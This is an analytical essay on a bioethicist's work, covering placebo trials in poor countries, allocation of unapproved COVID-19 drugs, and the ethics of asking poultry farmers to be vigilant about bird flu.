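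That answer works, but only because everyone agrees about what the job was. When livers are scarce, people disagree about whether the job is to find the patient in most danger or the one who would gain most, and testing a model would not show which job the hospital should have chosen. Defenders of the reliability view could reply that this is a question about justice, not trust. If so, a hospital could have a trustworthy model and still treat patients unjustly, so trustworthiness would assure patients of much less than they might suppose.

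The panel deliberately left distrust out of its framework because it considered distrust more than a lack of trust and thought it deserved a separate paper. This is a serious omission for allocation. The authors describe distrust of companies such as Optum as justified, and they note that marginalised communities may distrust healthcare because of how it has treated them. A patient with that history may delay or avoid appointments. Her medical bills would then be smaller, so software that uses cost to measure need would rank her even lower.

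## Ethics in epidemics, from trial drugs to bird flu

Webb wrote about companies' responsibility for unequal healthcare several years before he wrote about Optum. His first peer-reviewed article is about drug companies. In both that article and his later work on epidemics, he starts from a case in medical research or public health and asks what the people involved owe one another.

### Placebos in poor countries

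In a placebo-controlled trial, researchers compare a drug with a dummy treatment. If an effective treatment already exists, ethics committees in rich countries normally expect the comparison group to get it. In a poor country most patients may have no access to that treatment, so a sponsor can argue that a placebo leaves them no worse off. In *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research*, Landes (2005) traces the breakdown of consensus on such trials to studies in 1994 that aimed to stop mothers passing HIV to their children.

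Webb (2018), in *Putting placebo‐controlled trials in developing countries to the interpersonal justifiability test*, starts from the intuitions that these trials are wrong, but that they are more acceptable when the aim is a treatment for the developing world than when the sponsor intends the treatment for rich patients. He argues that calling the trials exploitative does not explain the difference, because the sponsor may be exploiting the participants equally in both cases.

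He turns instead to the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who tested arguments by asking whether they still work when particular people make them to each other. In one of Cohen's examples, a child has been kidnapped. A friend might reasonably tell the parents that children belong with their families, that this child will come home only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The kidnapper cannot justify his demand that way, because he is the one keeping the child from coming home. In Cohen's terms, a policy lacks a comprehensive justification if it makes sense only because some people are behaving in ways they cannot justify.

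Webb thinks drug companies are in a similar position. An outsider could point out that the participants would have gone untreated anyway, but a company cannot use this defence if it helped cause the lack of treatment. He argues that the companies are at least partly to blame for the inequality in care that makes the trials possible, and that there is good evidence that they fail Cohen's test. He suggests that the test might also suit research on vulnerable people in richer countries.

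The argument is more useful for assigning blame than for deciding what an ethics committee should do. The parents may still be right to pay, and a committee may still be right to approve a trial whose sponsor could not justify itself to the participants. In *Struggling with the Dilemma of Exploitation in the Developing World*, Jansen describes the harm that refusing could do: if researchers had to test new drugs against existing treatments, research in poor countries would become more expensive and those countries could lose its benefits. The verdict also depends on the sponsor, since a public agency with no influence over drug prices would pass more easily than a company, though participants who got its placebo would fare no better.

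### Unapproved drugs for COVID-19

In 2020 hospitals had to decide who should get scarce drugs that nobody had yet shown to work. One route to such drugs was expanded access, which *Professional Oversight of Emergency-Use Interventions and Monitoring Systems* (Lysaght, Schaefer and colleagues, 2022) defines as letting seriously ill patients take an experimental product outside a trial if they have no other treatment and cannot join a trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could also issue an Emergency Use Authorization, which temporarily permits the use of an unapproved product. Access outside trials can draw money and volunteers away from the studies that would show whether a drug helps.

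Webb, Shah and Fernandez Lynch, in *Ethically Allocating COVID-19 Drugs Via Pre-approval Access and Emergency Use Authorization*, proposed principles for sharing out the doses. The article appeared in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in September 2020. In his CV Webb gives it another title, "Allocating Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for COVID-19", but the permanent identifier is the same, so this is one article. The authors want allocation to minimise harm, maximise benefit and promote fairness, and they draw four more specific rules from these aims:

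- Patients who decline a trial should have lower priority, whether the trial is of the drug they want or of another experimental product with a comparable balance of risks and benefits.
- Treatment protocols run by institutions should come before requests for single patients, because they can produce better data.
- Within a protocol, doctors should choose patients by the usual clinical criteria, using whatever evidence there is.
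- Protocols should be spread across a diverse range of sites, particularly those that serve marginalised groups.

PhilArchive lists ten commentaries on the article from the same issue. "The Decision to Enroll in a Clinical Trial Should Be Unencumbered", by Luke Gelinas and Barbara Bierer, addresses the first rule. If a hospital has ten doses for 100 patients, moving a patient to the bottom of the list amounts to refusing her the drug, and she may join a trial only to avoid that. Webb and colleagues recognised this risk and asked for special attention to voluntariness and distrust. But patients with good reason to distrust medical research are more likely to decline a trial, so the rule could penalise them for having been treated badly before. The argument for the rule is that patients who can get a drug without risking a placebo have little reason to join the trial that everyone else depends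 on.

Kayte Spector-Bagdady and colleagues called the access pathways inherently unfair, and Akilah Jefferson proposed an anti-racist model of allocation. Spreading protocols across more hospitals would help patients who live near the new sites, but it would not decide which of them got the drug. Tom Tomlinson suggested flipping a coin. Random selection gives patients equal chances and creates a comparison group, so doctors could learn from the patients who missed out. A later variant gives some patients better odds than others. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* takes up this approach and cites US data in which Black patients were less likely than White patients to receive COVID-19 medicines.

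The journal's editorial, *The Limits of Individualism*, raises a difficulty for the second rule, although its author, Magnus, did not aim it at Webb. It describes an expanded access programme for convalescent plasma, which is blood plasma from people who have recovered. The FDA approved the programme in April 2020, and the Mayo Clinic ran it for more than 20,000 critically ill patients at over 2,000 sites. Nobody assigned the patients at random, so Magnus thinks doctors learned very little about whether plasma worked. A large protocol may well produce better data than thousands of separate requests and still not show whether the treatment works.

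Mastroleo and Smith (2020), in *Allocating Scarce Unproven Interventions during Public Health Emergencies*, compared the proposal with MEURI, a framework that grew out of the World Health Organization's response to Ebola in West Africa. The Pan American Health Organization interprets MEURI as allowing access outside trials only when researchers cannot run studies, for example because the health system is overwhelmed. Patients would then have few trials to decline, so the most disputed of the four rules would seldom apply. In the United States, however, trials and access outside them ran at the same time.

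Webb, Shah and Fernandez Lynch answered their commentators in a four-page reply, "No Easy Answers in Allocating Unapproved COVID-19 Drugs Outside Clinical Trials".

Webb's next pandemic work was for the UK Pandemic Ethics Accelerator, in its work stream on public values, transparency and governance. The Usher Institute names no reports or articles by him from that job, so his own contribution is hard to identify.

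### How vigilance differs from surveillance

Webb returned to epidemics in March 2026 with "Towards an ethics of vigilance in public health", about bird flu. By early January, the United States had confirmed 71 human cases since 2024, with the first death a year earlier. Most of the recent cases were mild, but historically the disease has killed more than half the people known to have caught it. Health authorities fear a mutation that would let it spread easily between people.

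The British government asks the public to report dead wild birds. It demands far more of poultry farmers, who must keep their flocks away from wild birds, clean housing, equipment and footwear, record bird movements and report suspected cases. In the UK and some American states, farmers who break such rules can go to prison. Webb wants to know when a government may ask this of people, and he thinks ethicists have neglected the question because they have focused on surveillance.

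For Webb, vigilance differs from surveillance because it involves looking ahead. Someone who watches burglars empty her house is not being vigilant, however closely she watches. Similarly, an agency can keep counting cases once an epidemic is out of control, but it is too late to be vigilant about transmission. It can still be vigilant about deaths if they have not begun to rise. Webb rejects an earlier distinction by the sociologists Weir and Mykhalovskiy, who held that surveillance studies focus on people while vigilance also covers threats such as environmental disasters. He points out that health agencies already keep wastewater, animal markets and bird migration under surveillance.

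Vigilance also requires more of ordinary people than surveillance does. Surveillance may intrude on their privacy, but officials and health professionals do most of the work. How much a person must do to be vigilant depends on their role. A train passenger need only report a suspicious bag, while a security guard who watches the warehouse all night but never checks the locks is failing at the job.

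This second contrast is less clear than the first. A farmer's duty to report sick birds looks much like a doctor's duty to report an infectious disease, which Webb counts as surveillance. He also says that surveillance with a precautionary motive should count as vigilance. Health agencies do much of their routine monitoring to catch outbreaks early, so that monitoring would qualify. The farmers differ mainly in the cleaning and the barriers.

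Webb also distinguishes vigilance from solidarity, which he takes to mean care and mutual obligation expressed in collective action. Members of a neighbourhood watch may act out of solidarity, but a farmer can have a duty to follow biosecurity law without feeling any bond with other farmers. Some vigilance damages solidarity, as when a government asks people to inform on their neighbours. His extreme example is the Stasi, the East German secret police, whose informers' vigilance served a bad end.

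Webb concludes that vigilance is a form of precautionary action, meant to make a harm less likely or to limit it. Weir and Mykhalovskiy had contrasted the two, arguing that precaution bans a dangerous activity while vigilance lets it continue but monitors it. Webb replies that precaution can do either. Governments banned ozone-destroying chemicals before they had definitive evidence of harm, but a precautionary policy on antibiotics might ban some uses on farms and only monitor their use in hospitals.

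He admits that this leaves the precautionary principle indeterminate, which is a serious problem. Chappell (2021), in *Pandemic Ethics and Status Quo Risk*, argues that health institutions repeatedly chose inaction during COVID-19 and called it caution, because they exaggerated the risks of medical intervention and neglected the greater risks of doing nothing. Poultry vaccines could provoke the same dispute. The meat industry opposes them partly on the cautious-sounding ground that vaccination might hide infections, but leaving birds unvaccinated is also risky.

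### Why a farmer might stay silent

If a farmer reports suspected bird flu, the authorities may kill every bird on the farm, including healthy ones. If she keeps quiet, she may escape a cull, and outbreaks elsewhere could raise the price of what she sells. But if only a few farmers take precautions, all farmers are in more danger. Webb calls this a coordination problem and thinks legal enforcement may benefit farmers themselves, since it makes their neighbours more likely to comply.

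An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard for the law to get farmers to report bird flu. A farmer with a flock worth £200,000 sees a few sick hens and thinks there is a 60% chance that she will lose all the birds if she says nothing, an expected loss of £120,000. If reporting means a certain cull without compensation, it costs her £200,000, so silence is cheaper even if every other farmer reports. This makes the problem harder than an ordinary coordination problem, in which knowing that others will comply would be enough. If the government pays half the value of the flock, reporting costs her £100,000, which is less than the expected loss from silence.

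Webb defends compensation mainly as a matter of reciprocity, though he also thinks it encourages compliance. In his view, a state that asks people to take risks for public health should support them, for instance by subsidising biosecurity or paying for culled livestock, and must act on what they report. He says that after January 2025 American federal agencies reportedly withheld bird flu reports and cancelled briefings, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lost more than 600 staff. He argues that a farmer no longer has a duty to report as part of a coordinated public health effort if nobody will respond, though she still has legal duties and duties to her animals.

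That conclusion may be too strong, because a farmer can rarely know that everyone will ignore her report, and a weakened agency might still warn the farm next door. A safer conclusion is that her duty shrinks as the chance of a useful response falls.

### Whether to ask, and what to give in return

Webb draws two sets of questions for health authorities from the case. The first is about whether to practise vigilance at all, and he describes it as broadly consequentialist, meaning that the answers depend mostly on risks and benefits. An authority should ask whether what it fears is really bad, whether it could end the dangerous practice instead, how vigilance could work and what it will do when a warning comes. It should then ask whether involving ordinary citizens would do more harm than good. Governments tend to build warning systems after a crisis and neglect them as memories of it fade.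 Webb therefore wants governments to state in advance when a system must stay in place and when they could scale it back.

The second set is about what the authority owes the people it asks. Four of these questions affect how demanding a request is or how strong the reasons to comply are.

| Question | Effect, according to Webb | Poultry farmers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is vigilance in their own interest? | Makes the request less demanding | Prevention protects the flock, but a report may lead to a cull |
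| Do they already have similar duties? | Makes it less burdensome | They must look after their birds anyway |
| Do they help to create the risk? | Makes it less burdensome | Crowded sheds help the virus spread |
| Are they the only people who can do it? | Gives them more reason to act, but no less of a burden | The public cannot walk in and clean a shed |

Any compensation should cover harm without becoming a reward, so that nobody looks for dead birds to make money. The case for enforcing vigilance by law is stronger when the threat is more serious, the people involved have greater responsibilities and penalties are more likely to work.

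"Burdensome" has two senses here. Disinfecting a shed costs a farmer the same whether or not she helped to create the risk, but her part in creating it affects how far she can complain. Webb also refers sometimes to farmers and sometimes to farm workers, who may be in very different positions. A labourer on an hourly wage did not design the sheds and may lose work after a cull, while the compensation goes to whoever owns the birds.

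He also does not rank the questions or say how much evidence is enough. He thinks it disrespectful to enlist citizens without evidence that their help is necessary, but precaution means acting before the evidence is conclusive. Two governments could work through his list and make opposite decisions. He presents the paper as a beginning, and suggests that researchers ask people who have received such requests what they think their responsibilities are. He also says that thinking about risk in AI safety, climate policy and disaster management could inform the ethics of vigilance.

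### Factory farming

Webb is firmest on whether to end the dangerous practice. He thinks nuclear power is worth keeping under watch, because the move to green energy needs it and its risks are manageable. He leaves open whether research that makes pathogens more dangerous is worth its risks. But he thinks factory farming is not worth keeping, even under watch. Crowded, unsanitary sheds help bird flu spread and reach people, and he also objects to the harm to the climate and the birds. In some American culls, farms have sealed the sheds and raised the temperature until the birds died.

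Much of this case does not depend on bird flu. Someone who cares less about chickens, or more about cheap food, could accept every one of Webb's questions and answer this one differently. He acknowledges that a ban would put people out of work and lose a government votes, and that one country's ban would not stop a virus that emerged in another. But he does not compare factory farms with what might replace them. If people ate as much poultry as they do now, but from outdoor flocks, more farmed birds would mix with wild ones, which the current rules try to prevent. His argument is strongest if people eat far less poultry.

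It is also hard to reconcile with his account of reciprocity. If the state pays for culled flocks, it covers part of the cost of a risk that intensive farming helps create, which makes it easier for the industry to continue. Webb could answer that farmers who generate the risk are owed less, or that the state should pay only while it phases the industry out. But if the state paid less, farmers with sick hens would be more tempted not to report them.
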